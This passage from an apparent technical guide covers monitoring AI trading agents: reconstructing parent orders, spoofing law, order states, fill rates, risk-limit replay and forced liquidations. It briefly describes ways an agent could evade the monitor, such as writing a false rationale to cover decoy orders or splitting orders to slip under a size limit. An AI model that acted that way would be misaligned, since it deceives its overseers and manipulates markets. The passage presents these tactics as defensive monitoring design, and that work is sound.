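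An outside auditor, or a firm with incomplete logs, may have no parent identifiers. Researchers often lack them too, and have published rules for grouping trades into probable parent orders. Sagade and colleagues use a method from Korajczyk and Murphy, which treats an uninterrupted run of trades on the same side by the same exchange member as one order if it is large enough. They set the minimum size at €100,000 and also require the order to last at least two hours.

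Van Kervel and Menkveld instead gather all of an institution's trades in one share on one day and test how one-sided they are. If $B$ is the number of shares bought and $S$ the number sold, directionality is

$$D = \frac{|B - S|}{B + S}$$

They keep the group as one order if $D$ is at least 0.90, so the smaller side is at most 5% of the total. They join orders across days if the institution traded in the last half hour of one day and the first half hour of the next. The test on $D$ excluded 11.5% of the orders they had assembled.

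Putniņš and Barbara (2020), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, apply a stricter version to Australian data in which the regulator can identify individual accounts. All of an account's trades in a share on a given day must be on the same side, their value must exceed that day's median for such orders, and the first and last trades must be at least two hours apart.

All these rules can fail when decisions overlap. Suppose the purchase of 50,000 shares runs from 10:00 to 11:00 as before, and a second decision by the same agent leads to other trades in Alder Foods. Ignoring the two-hour minimum, the two main rules would give these results:

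| Second decision | Same-side runs | 90% directionality |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 20,000 shares from 10:30 to 11:30 | One purchase of 70,000 | One purchase of 70,000 |
| Sell 1,000 shares in one trade at 10:30 | Two purchases; the sale is below the cut-off and disappears | One purchase that absorbs the sale ($D$ = 0.96) |
| Sell 5,000 shares in small trades from 10:30 to 10:40 | The purchase breaks into pieces, and the small ones disappear | No order at all ($D$ = 0.82) |

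When both decisions are to buy, the monitor will falsely report that the first purchase was 40% too large and that the second never happened. The single sale at 10:30 causes a more dangerous error, because both rules hide a trade that runs against the stated plan, which is the kind of trade a monitor needs to detect when looking for manipulation.

Even without overlaps, these rules suit research on large orders better than surveillance. The median parent order in Beason and Wahal's data was worth \$17,000 and lasted 19 minutes, so it would fail both the size and the duration requirements. Because the rules work from completed trades, they leave out cancelled orders, which are the main evidence of spoofing. They also cannot recover the size the trader originally planned, so every order they reconstruct looks complete, even if the trader wanted twice as much.

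Stitching child orders together is still better than comparing each one with a rationale. A firm can test a stitching rule on orders whose true parents it knows, to learn how often the rule merges separate decisions or splits a single one in its own trading. The monitor should label any parent order it has inferred and should not raise an alert over size based only on an inferred parent.

### When a language model sets the schedule

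So far the algorithm has followed fixed rules and only the trading decision came from a language model. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, gave the slicing to a language model as well. In their system, PACE, a planner reads recent prices and volumes before the order starts. It gives every five-minute slot a score from −1 to 1, and states its confidence in the scores as a number from 0 to 1. Software then calculates each slot's share of the order:

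$$w_n = (1 - \lambda c)\frac{1}{N} + \lambda c\,\frac{e^{a_n}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of slots, $a_n$ is the score of slot $n$, and $c$ is the confidence. The first term is an even split and the second is the model's preference. The constant $\lambda$, set at 0.3, limits how far the model can move the schedule. With six slots, an even split gives each about 17%. Even if the model is fully confident and gives one slot the top score and the rest the lowest, the top slot gets just under 30%.

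A second component, the executor, adjusts the quantity every minute to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the even amount. In one sale, it raised an order from 200 to 300 shares when the price was relatively high and cut a later order to 100 when the price fell.

Shen and colleagues tested PACE on 210 randomly generated parent orders, using Shenzhen Stock Exchange prices from April 2026 and running each order eight times. PACE beat an even schedule by 1.02 basis points (hundredths of a percent), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 2.12, when it used DeepSeek-v4-flash as the model and placed orders that accepted the price on offer. The fills were simulated and no order exceeded 10,000 shares, so the advantage may not hold for large live orders.

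The main consequence for a monitor is more text. PACE instructs the executor to give brief reasons before the plan and before each minute's adjustment, so a 50-minute order can produce one plan and about 50 short explanations on top of the original rationale. These explanations can appear to contradict the rationale. PACE also instructs the executor to buy less now if it expects the price to fall, so an agent may buy Alder Foods because of strong earnings while the executor, a few minutes later, predicts a lower price. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's prospects and the second is about the next few minutes.

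The monitor should attach the investment rationale to the parent order and the executor's explanations to the child orders. It can check a child order's size against the permitted range without reading the explanation.

PACE can also produce a burst of cancellations at the end of an order. In tests with passive orders, it spent the final minute cancelling whatever was still unfilled and trading the remainder at the available price. These final trades made up 18.8% of the quantity with DeepSeek-v4-flash, compared with 14.9% for an even schedule under the same conditions.

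### Cancelled orders and spoofing

In the simplest form of spoofing, a trader who wants to buy cheaply posts large sell orders that they don't intend to trade. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The spoofer buys from them and cancels the sell orders. An honest algorithm also posts many orders and cancels most of them, so a monitor cannot tell the two apart by cancellations alone.

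Beason and Wahal's tables show that such a rule would achieve little. The algorithms cancelled, without a fill, about 71% of the roughly 190 million child orders that could wait in the market. How quickly an order was cancelled is also a poor guide, because the median unfilled passive limit order lasted 45 seconds, while a quarter of the unfilled orders pegged to the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices lasted a tenth of a second or less.

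A price reaction is also weak evidence of spoofing, because honest orders produce the same effect that spoofers rely on. Within ten seconds of an unfilled passive limit order, the price had moved in the order's direction about a quarter of the time. The average move in that direction across all such orders was 0.84 basis points. At randomly chosen moments the average move was zero, so the orders themselves probably caused the movement.

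US law distinguishes spoofing from honest trading by intent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" in the futures and swaps markets that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates. Spoofing in shares falls under broader laws against manipulation and fraud. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the agency applies the ban. Industry groups had asked the agency to require proof that the trader also meant to manipulate the market, because honest and prohibited trading could otherwise look identical. The agency refused because the statute does not require such proof.

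The guidance protects ordinary cancellations. According to WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices*, spoofing requires an intent to cancel before execution, and recklessness is not enough. Orders, changes and cancellations that are part of a good-faith attempt to trade are not spoofing. Under the CFTC's earlier proposal, which the 2013 document describes, a partial fill does not by itself clear an order of suspicion, though a trader may cancel the rest in good faith. Under the proposal, a single instance can also break the law, so a monitor that waits for a repeated pattern may miss a violation.

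The agency imposed its first penalty under the ban in July 2013, on Panther Energy Trading. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Update Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case*, showing "some degree" of intent to cancel is a much lighter burden than the agency faced before. A jury later convicted Panther's owner, Michael Coscia, of spoofing and fraud, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the conviction (*United States v. Coscia*, 2017).

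A monitor can adapt the test from that ruling. The court reasoned that an honest trader cancels an order because of something that happens after placing it, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to trade. The programmer who built Coscia's software testified that its large orders were meant as decoys. The software cancelled them if they began to fill, which is the opposite of what an algorithm trying to complete a real order would do. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders filled, but fewer than 0.1% of his large ones did. By comparison, 31% of the passive limit orders in Beason and Wahal's data filled.

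Once a monitor has reassembled the parent order, it can look for signs of a real attempt to trade. In the Alder Foods example, every order is a buy order, each cancellation follows a price change or the end of a slice, a new order for the same shares immediately replaces each cancelled one, and the account completes the purchase. If the same account had posted an order to sell 20,000 shares at 10:20 and withdrawn it after buying more cheaply, that order would belong to no parent order and would contradict the stated plan.

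A spoofer could also write a false rationale for the decoy. An agent might claim that it wants to buy 50,000 shares, cancel nearly all the buy orders, and meanwhile sell 3,000 shares at the higher price those orders produced. Each child order would match its parent, and the parent would match the rationale. To catch this, the monitor has to compare parent orders with each other as well as with their rationales, and look for a large order that barely fills while a small one on the opposite side fills easily.

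The log should record what triggered each cancellation. Fixed-rule software can do this automatically, for example by storing the new best bid that made an order out of date. If a language model decides when to cancel, the monitor should check that the price change the model cites actually happened.

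## Partial fills, rejections and orders that never arrived

After reassembling a parent order, the monitor compares the quantity traded with the quantity the agent stated. If the quantity traded is smaller, the market may have supplied too few shares, a broker may have refused the order, or the order may never have left the firm. Each cause leaves a different record, and the labels in those records can be misleading.

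### How an order can end

Brokers and exchanges commonly report on orders through FIX, a shared messaging standard. FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* defines the cumulative quantity as the amount executed so far and the remaining quantity as the amount that can still execute. A monitor needs both quantities, and a separate field gives the order's status.

Suppose an agent states that it will buy 10,000 shares, and software sends an order for exactly that number.

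| How the order stands | Shares to count as traded | What explains a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filled | 10,000 | There is no gap in size |
| Partly filled | The cumulative quantity so far | The rest may still trade, so it is too early to judge |
| Cancelled | Anything from zero to 9,999 | Depends on who cancelled it and why |
| Expired | Anything from zero to 9,999 | The order's time limit ran out |
| Rejected | Normally zero | The broker or exchange refused it |
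| Never sent | Zero | Only the firm's own logs can show the cause |

In FIX, "partially filled" applies only to an order that is still open. If 6,000 shares trade and the trader cancels the rest, the final status is "canceled". A monitor that treats "canceled" as "nothing traded" will miss those 6,000 shares, so it should always check the cumulative quantity too.

Labels also differ between venues. On the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, an order that fails validation, for example for lack of funds, moves from "pending" to "canceled", according to the exchange's *Order lifecycle*. A count of cancelled orders on Kraken therefore includes both orders that other traders could see and orders that never reached the market.

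A request to cancel also does not stop trading at once. In one FIX example, a trader asks to cancel an order for 10,000 shares after 2,000 have traded. Another 3,000 trade while the request is on its way, and 1,000 more trade after the broker acknowledges it but before the cancellation takes effect. The order ends as cancelled with 6,000 shares executed. In a variant, all 5,000 remaining shares trade after the acknowledgment and the broker rejects the cancellation as too late, so an agent that wrote "I am stopping at 2,000 shares" would own 10,000.

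Some orders are cancelled without the trader deciding to cancel them. Kraken can cancel every order placed through a FIX connection when that connection drops. It also offers a countdown timer that cancels all open orders unless the trader's software keeps resetting it. Other orders include an instruction to cancel, such as the immediate-or-cancel order, which the handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, describes as executing whatever it can on arrival and leaving nothing waiting in the market. FIX gives the unfilled part of such an order the status "canceled", although most orders that end because of a time instruction become "expired".

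An order's final status can still change. A broker can reject an order after acknowledging it, and an exchange can correct or annul a trade after the order has finished. The monitor should repeat the comparison whenever a correction arrives.

### How often simulated orders fill

There is little evidence on fills. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of language-model trading systems and found that they generally described agent design more clearly than execution assumptions. Xue is more explicit about execution, and tested one rule-based agent under several execution settings in the TradeArena simulator. The agent traded three artificial assets over 120 decision periods, and the results are averages of three runs.

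| Execution setting | Fill rate |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.965 |
| Default "realistic" | 0.876 |
| Constrained latency | 0.722 |
| Latency stress test | 0.611 |

Latency, here the delay before a submitted order can trade, reduced the fill rate far more than high trading costs (0.871) or low liquidity (0.884) did.

Xue lists the fill rate among the simulator's metrics but gives no formula for it. The rate probably counts orders rather than shares, so 0.876 shouldn't be taken to mean that the agent obtained 87.6% of the shares it asked for. In the six sets of crisis results on the TradeArena benchmark card, the fill rate and the rejection rate always add up to 100%. The low-liquidity result also suggests that the rate counts orders. The simulator caps each fill at a fraction of the period's trading volume, so thinner trading should produce smaller fills, yet the rate was slightly higher than under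 the default setting. That could happen if a partly filled order counts as filled. A firm should not use these figures to estimate how far traded quantities will fall short of stated ones.

Xue also ran the rule-based agent on five years of historical prices for the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether, with weekly decisions. The simulator rejected 62 orders with the risk layer on (a fill rate of 0.863) and 221 with it off (0.526). This is probably because purchases in the simulator cannot exceed the available cash, and the risk layer cuts oversized requests before they reach that limit. Switching the risk layer off therefore removes the mismatches caused by its cuts but adds mismatches caused by rejected orders.

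The simulator also rejected fewer orders from language models when the risk layer was on. Over 52 weekly decisions on these assets, it rejected 26 orders from one model with the layer on and 42 with it off. For another model, it rejected 22 and 35. In a separate hourly test on 51 American shares, two models had fill rates of 71.9% and 63.6%.

TradeArena's documentation describes the default settings as assumptions for stress tests, so a firm needs to calculate its own rates, separately by number of orders and by quantity.

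### Orders and protections lost on the way

Some orders never leave the firm because software drops them on purpose. TradeArena skips trades below a minimum value, so an agent that raises a target from 30.0% to 30.1% of its portfolio may produce no order. Other requests fail a check. On DX Terminal Pro, 99.9% of submitted transactions settled, but that figure covers only requests that had passed the system's checks. Barton and colleagues counted malformed and prohibited requests separately. In another internal test, upgrades to the model raised the share of correctly built transactions from 87% to 96%, and checks outside the model closed most of the remaining gap. A monitor should start from the agent's decisions, because one that starts from submitted orders would miss the requests that failed.

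An opening order can also succeed while the order meant to protect the position fails. This happened to 24 of 35 new positions in the 48-hour episode on DXAP, because the software could not retry after the quota error. The opening trades could still match their rationales in instrument, side, size and price, so a monitor that checked only those fields would miss the failure.

This fault can be expensive. Barton and colleagues estimate that attaching a stop at a 2% loss and a target at a 4% gain would have improved the average result on DXAP by 39 basis points per position. About 60% of the benefit would have come from avoiding losses on positions that the exchange otherwise liquidated. They recommend a single operation that opens a position together with its protection. Until that exists, a monitor can check for the protective order immediately after each opening trade and report any failure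 to the engineers who can fix it.

Failed tool calls are another source of missing orders. In one DXAP test, 14.9% of tool calls returned errors even though the transport layer, the software that carries messages between systems, reported success because the messages and replies had been delivered. Agents use tools for many things besides trading, so 14.9% is not an order rejection rate. But if an agent tries to buy 500 shares and gets an "insufficient funds" error, software that checks only whether a reply arrived will record a purchase, and the agent may plan its next trade around shares it doesn't own. Barton and colleagues' rule for their own research is to trust reconstructed fills over anything an agent writes about its results.

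The opposite mistake is to resend an order that did arrive. FIX allows a broker to reject a second order with the same client identifier as an earlier one. The original order still stands, so the monitor should not count this rejection as a missing trade.

### How a partial fill affects later decisions

A monitor that misreads one fill can wrongly flag later trades. Suppose an agent with no shares in Alder Foods orders 10,000 and gets 6,200, and the broker cancels the rest. The agent later decides to hold 5,000 shares, so it sells 1,200. A monitor that recorded the first order as completely filled calculates that the agent should sell 5,000, and reports that it sold 3,800 too few.

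The error persists if the monitor keeps adding up order sizes instead of fills:

| Decision | Actual holding before | Order sent | Holding the monitor assumes | Order the monitor expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10,000 | 0 | Buy 10,000 | 0 | Buy 10,000 |
| Hold 5,000 | 6,200 | Sell 1,200 | 10,000 | Sell 5,000 |
| Close the position | 5,000 | Sell 5,000 | 8,800 | Sell 8,800 |

The same assumption can hide a real error. If the agent wrongly believes it owns 10,000 shares, it will sell 5,000 and end up with 1,200. A monitor that makes the same mistake will see the sale it expected.

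To avoid both problems, the monitor should work out the expected order from actual holdings and open orders:

$$q = T - (H + B - S)$$

Here $T$ is the target holding and $H$ is the current holding, calculated from cumulative filled quantities. $B$ and $S$ are the remaining quantities of open buy and sell orders. A positive $q$ means the agent needs to buy, and a negative $q$ means it needs to sell or cancel open buy orders.

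In the example, the broker has cancelled the remainder, so $q$ is 5,000 − 6,200 = −1,200, which matches the sale. If the order for the other 3,800 shares were still open, $q$ would be 5,000 − (6,200 + 3,800) = −5,000. The agent's software could achieve this by cancelling the 3,800 and selling 1,200, so the monitor has to count the cancellation as part of carrying out the decision. Selling 5,000 and leaving the purchase open would reach the same target if everything filled, but the account would have buy and sell orders for the same share open at once and might trade with itself.

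A monitor can count fills twice when a trader amends an order. In another FIX example, 1,100 shares have traded when the broker accepts an increase in the order from 10,000 to 12,000 shares. The amended order gets a new identifier, but its cumulative quantity still includes the 1,100 and eventually reaches 12,000. A monitor that adds the last cumulative quantity under each identifier will get 13,100. It should use only the latest cumulative quantity for an order and its amendments. If the trader instead cancels an order and submits a separate new one, each has its own cumulative quantity and the monitor should add them.

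Timing can still cause a small mismatch. Suppose the 3,800 shares are open, the agent's software asks to cancel them, and 800 trade before the cancellation takes effect. The holding is now 7,000, so the correct sale is 2,000, but software that read the earlier figure will sell 1,200. If the records include both the holding the software used and the broker's figure, a reviewer can see that the software carried out the decision correctly but with outdated information.

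### When unfilled orders become suspicious

Most unfilled orders have an ordinary explanation, but an agent that repeatedly says it is making large trades and completes almost none of them may be spoofing. *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al* quotes the agency's guidance that, to tell the difference, it intends to consider the market context and the trader's pattern of activity, including how their orders fill. Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* lists examples of spoofing from the guidance, including creating a false appearance of market depth and overloading a venue's quotation system.

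How an order ended helps the monitor decide which orders to examine. An order that the venue rejects before displaying it cannot create false depth, and neither can the unfilled part of an immediate-or-cancel order. Large numbers of such orders could still overload a venue, so the monitor should count them. An order that stayed at a realistic price until it expired was available to anyone who wanted to trade with it, so it is poor evidence that the agent intended to cancel. Visible orders that the agent or its software withdrew deserve the closest attention.

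A run of failures can look more significant than it is. Suppose 30% of comparable honest orders receive at least a partial fill. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of 20 orders in a row receiving nothing would be $0.7^{20}$, or about 1 in 1,250. But 20 buy orders placed on one morning may all go unfilled because the price kept rising. Barton and colleagues found that treating positions opened on the same day as independent evidence made their uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. Twenty failures on 20 different days are much harder to attribute to the market.

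The reviewer can also compare large orders with small ones. An order for 20,000 shares should get at least a partial fill about as often as an order for 500 that waits at the same price for the same time. If an agent's large orders get any fill much less often, a shortage of willing sellers is a poor explanation, and the reviewer should check whether the agent withdrew them sooner.

Even a single case should go to a reviewer if an account trades in the opposite direction while its large order is visible, and the agent's side then withdraws that order without a recorded price change or other trigger.

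## Trades cut, blocked or closed by risk limits

The agent's firm, the firm's broker and the exchange each enforce trading limits that can reduce or block an order before it reaches any market. Limits can also close a position later, without a new decision by the agent. In both cases the executed trades may not match the agent's rationale, but most limits follow fixed rules, so a monitor with the right records can recalculate their effects.

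### What the limits restrict

| Limit | What it restricts | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum position | The holding in one instrument after the trade | Cuts or blocks the order |
| Maximum order size | The shares or value in a single order | Blocks the order or forces a split |
| Turnover limit | The total value traded per decision or per day | Cuts several orders at once |
| Price collar | The distance between the order's price and a reference price | Blocks or cancels the order |
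| Credit or capital threshold | The total exposure of a customer or a firm | Blocks further orders |
| Message limit | The number of orders, changes and cancellations in a period | Delays or stops new messages |
| Loss limit | The losses of an account over a period | Stops new trades and may close positions |
| Stop or liquidation | The loss on one position, or the collateral behind it | Closes the position |

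A trader cannot override a hard block. A soft block produces a warning, and the trader can still send the order.

A limit can explain why an order was smaller than the amount the agent stated only if software enforces that limit after the agent decides. On DX Terminal Pro, software enforced a maximum trade size, which Barton and colleagues report could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and a maximum slippage, from 0.10% to 50%. These caps could explain a smaller order, but the slider for trade size could not, because it guided the model through its prompt before the model chose an amount.

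### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), known as the market access rule. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), written by the agency's staff, summarises it. A broker's controls must:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold;
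- reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates;
- block orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade, and orders that fail any other legal requirement that applies before entry;
- restrict access to authorised people, and send surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades.

The rule covers orders from both computers and people, but not futures contracts. It sets no dollar amounts. Each broker chooses its own thresholds, must be able to justify them, and must review its controls regularly. The rule was still in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations, in July 2026.

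The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets the EU's standards for firms that trade by algorithm. Article 15 begins by requiring firms to apply price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and message limits to orders in all financial instruments. The text in Better Regulation's *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, which has applied since January 2018, requires collars that differ between instruments and work both on single orders and over a period. The regulation's preamble adds that firms should have real-time alerts for breaches of their limits. Exchanges run their own price collars and size limits under a companion standard, in the FCA Handbook's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*.

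These provisions require firms and exchanges to prevent, reject or cancel orders. Resizing an order, as TradeArena's risk layer does, is a firm's own design choice. Resizing is also less obvious afterward, because the smaller order reaches the market and looks like any other.

The firm running a trading agent can usually reconstruct its own limits but not its broker's. Under the US rule, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over its financial controls, and only the broker can adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The firm may therefore have an order rejected without learning which limit caused it.

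### How often TradeArena's risk layer cut trades

For the hourly test on 51 US shares, Xue capped each holding at 8% of the portfolio and also limited turnover. Over 40 decisions, the risk layer made the following numbers of clips:

| Strategy | Clips |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 2,924 |
| Equal-weight buy-and-hold | 2,040 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,200 |
| Rule-based agent | 672 |
| Minimum-variance optimiser | 357 |

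Forty decisions on 51 shares produce 2,040 target weights, but GPT-5.5 has 2,924 clips. The figures must therefore count individual cuts, presumably because one target can break several limits. Dividing them by the number of targets doesn't give the share of targets that were clipped.

The number of clips is also a poor measure of recklessness. The buy-and-hold portfolio puts about 2% in each share, far below the 8% cap, yet its total equals one clip per share per hour, possibly because of the turnover limit. A tighter limit can evidently cut trades more deeply without cutting them more often. In a separate test on three artificial assets, the layer clipped a rule-based agent an average of 128 times under a strict policy with a 20% position cap, 143 times with a 35% cap and 133 times with a 50% cap.

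The size of the cuts is more informative. At one decision, GPT-5.5 proposed positions in Alphabet's two share classes, GOOGL and GOOG (correlation 0.994), together worth 1.6 times the portfolio's value. The risk layer approved 0.095 times. The 8% cap alone would have allowed 0.16 times for the pair, so another limit must have reduced it further. GPT-5.5 proposed the same 1.6 times again 29 decisions later.

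Xue summarises such cuts in a calibration score. The gap is the sum of the absolute changes that the risk layer makes to the target weights, and the intended exposure is the sum of the absolute weights the agent asked for:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{gap}}{\max(1,\ \text{intended exposure})}\right)$$

For the Alphabet pair alone, the gap is 1.6 − 0.095 = 1.505, assuming the layer only reduced the weights. Dividing the gap by 1.6 gives 0.941, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.059. A score of 1 would mean the limits changed nothing.

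When limits only shrink positions and the intended exposure is at least 1, the score equals the approved fraction, here 0.095/1.6. When the intended exposure is below 1, the formula divides the gap by 1 instead, which makes the score too high for small proposals. If an agent asks for a 10% position in one stock and the risk layer blocks the entire trade, the gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A firm that uses the score should also record the approved fraction of each trade.

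### Whether telling the agent about its clips helps

Xue used a different test, a year of weekly decisions on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether, to measure the share of decisions at which the layer intervened. An intervention means that the layer clipped or blocked something or recorded a violation. It intervened at all of the first 13 decisions for each of the five models. In the last 13, it intervened at ten (77%) for GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and at nine (69%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

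The prompts in that test listed each model's recent clips, blocks, violations and rejected orders. Xue repeated the runs with invented reports and with no reports to see whether this information made a difference. The table shows the gap between intended and approved weights late in the year.

| Model | True reports | Invented reports | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.462 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
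| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.235 | 0.438 | 0.531 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.596 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| GLM-5 | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.592 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.504 | 0.592 | 0.615 |

Four of the five models ended with a smaller gap when they received true reports than when they received none, but only Gemini's gap was less than half as large. Kimi's was slightly larger. All five models also reduced their intended exposure over the year when they received no reports, so feedback can explain only part of the improvement. Each combination was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 (119 against 113) and GLM-5 (120 against 115) had slightly more clips in total with true reports than with none.

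False reports can change behaviour too. When Xue gave three of the models a fabricated account of repeated violations, all three proposed less exposure late in the year than they had with true reports, by 3.5% to 13.5% of the portfolio's value. Tampering with a risk report, like tampering with a news feed, would not show up as a mismatch, so a monitor should store each decision together with the risk report the agent saw.

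### Replaying the limits

To test whether limits explain a mismatch, a monitor can apply them again to what the agent said it wanted. This takes four steps:

1. Take the intended trade from the record of the rationale, not from the order software.
2. Load the limits in force at that moment, with the holdings, open orders, prices and account value that the risk layer used, and any turnover allowance already spent.
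3. Apply the limits in their original sequence, with the same rounding.
4. Compare the result with the parent order. If the instrument, side, quantity and any price limit match exactly, the limits explain the mismatch, and the monitor can record which limit was responsible.

The sequence in which limits are applied matters when one limit affects several trades. Suppose the agent that holds 1,000 shares of Alder Foods wants 5,000 more, and also wants 3,000 shares of a second fictional company, Birch Tools. Both stocks cost \$50 a share. The firm allows at most 5,000 shares of any one company and \$300,000 of trading per decision, and its software reduces all orders by the same proportion when their total exceeds the trading limit.

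| Calculation | Alder Foods | Birch Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purchase | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Position limit first, then turnover | 3,428 | 2,571 |
| Turnover limit first, then position | 3,750 | 2,250 |

If the software applied the position limit first and the monitor replays the limits in reverse, the monitor will wrongly report that the agent bought 322 too few shares of Alder Foods and 321 too many of Birch Tools. Because the calculation is exact, even a small difference means the monitor has a wrong input or something other than the limits changed the agent's order.

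The monitor also needs the history of each limit, because firms change limits during the day. If it checks a morning trade against the afternoon's limit, it may report a breach that never happened. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticises firms that raised credit thresholds without recording why or failed to ensure that temporary increases ended. For soft blocks, the monitor needs the record of who released the order, since no calculation can reproduce that person's judgement. FINRA recommends that staff document their reasons for each release and that a supervisor review them separately.

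Replay can also find a fault when the rationale and the order agree. Suppose the agent asks to hold 6,000 shares of Alder Foods, and the firm orders the full 5,000 more it needs. Comparing the request with the order shows no mismatch, but the replay produces an order for only 4,000, so either someone raised the limit or the risk layer failed.

### Citigroup's basket error

The replay has to begin with the intended trade, as a human trader's mistake in London shows. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader meant to sell \$58 million of European shares as part of a hedge. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for value, which created a basket worth \$444 billion. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the units by −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

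| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | \$444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | \$248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | \$7 billion |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | \$163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | \$24.6 billion |

By then Citigroup had sold \$1.4 billion of shares, including parts of orders that the system later suspended. Automatic controls had blocked or suspended orders worth about 94% of the mistaken basket. Most of the other \$24.6 billion went unsold because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day and the trader cancelled after 14 minutes. Citigroup still sold 24 times the intended amount. The error cost the firm \$48 million, and the regulators later fined it about £62 million in total.

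The order system had listed 711 warnings in one window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader overrode all the soft ones at once. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. Since those blocks stopped only 58 orders, some orders must have broken both the value limit and the share limit. Here too, a count of interventions overstates the number of trades affected.

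A replay that started from the \$444 billion basket could have accounted for each reduction, and a monitor might have closed the case. If the replay had started from the intended \$58 million, which was below the limits on total value, it would have predicted an order for \$58 million, and the \$196 billion that left the order system would have stood out immediately.

The firm's monitoring did not catch the error. One system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and a team covering for absent colleagues did not escalate the 284 alerts about large orders. The trader found the error after noticing a growing short position of \$800 million instead of the expected long position of \$1.075 billion. A monitor that closes alerts explained by risk limits should therefore still count them and notify someone when the number jumps.

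The PRA also describes a case from May 2018 in which an exchange's order limit left Citigroup with only one side of a two-sided trade. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its limit of €20 million per order. Staff split the purchase and got 2,000,000 shares into the closing auction, but they did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost \$2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. A surveillance system could easily mistake this for manipulation of the closing price, but the two rejection messages are evidence that it was an accident.

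### What repeated clipping still reveals

Frequent cuts weaken the monitor's check on size, even when a replay explains every one. With a cap of 5,000 shares, stated targets of 6,000 and 600,000 lead to the same order. If an agent always requests far more than its limits allow, the limits determine its positions, and its orders will match the replay whatever size it was actually aiming for. The monitor should therefore track how far each agent's requests exceed its limits, and treat a matching size as weak evidence when the cut is large.

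Frequent clipping does not imply that the agent's reasons are false. Xue used an automatic check to flag rationales that cited information missing from the prompt or contradicted the price data. For one model, the risk layer intervened in 83% of the 18 decisions with the most such problems and in 91% of the others. The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that clips help identify unreliable explanations.

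The type of limit matters more than the number of clips. A blocked order in a security on the firm's restricted list deserves review even though it never reached the market, because the firm may have restricted the security over confidential information it holds. The replay shows why no order went out, but not why the agent wanted the trade. Repeatedly hitting a position cap is a more routine problem, which the firm may be able to fix by stating the cap in the agent's prompt.

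An agent that knows about a limit may learn to work around it. If the firm blocks single orders above 10,000 shares, the agent could make three decisions to buy 9,000 shares each. Each rationale would match its order, and no order would trigger the limit. To detect this, the monitor has to add up the agent's decisions in the same instrument over a period, much as the US rule requires brokers to check order sizes both individually and over a short period.

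### Positions that close without a new decision

When a stop order, loss limit or liquidation closes a position, the agent gives no new rationale to compare with the trade. On DX Terminal Pro, a holding could also end under the event's rules, because the system periodically eliminated the weakest token and compensated its holders.

Liquidations accounted for 205 of 6,400 closed positions on DXAP (3.2%) and 74% of gross losses, according to Barton and colleagues. A monitor that flagged every closing trade without a new rationale would raise 32 false alerts per thousand closed positions from liquidations alone. The rate would probably be higher on a live exchange, because DXAP's simulated accounts needed so little remaining collateral that liquidation came about twice as late as it would have on the real venue.

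The liquidations were also very unevenly spread. Agents that followed price momentum and had the highest setting for trading frequency held roughly 11% of the positions but had 128 of the liquidations. About 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with a little over 1% for all other agents. The median position had fivefold leverage in both calm and turbulent markets, and the share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth to 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. A single expected liquidation rate for all agents would therefore be too low for some and too high for most.

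The monitor should link each forced closure to its trigger rather than look for a new rationale. For a stop order, it can check that the trigger price matches the exit plan in the rationale that opened the position, and that the market reached that price. For a liquidation, it needs the exchange's notice and the collateral at the time. For a closure by the owner, it needs the log of the owner's command. A reviewer should examine any closing order that has no such trigger.

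As with a partial fill, the monitor must update its record of holdings before it judges the next decision. Otherwise an agent that buys back 4,500 shares after a stop order sold them will seem to have doubled its position.

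## Hedges, netting and orders that run against the stated view

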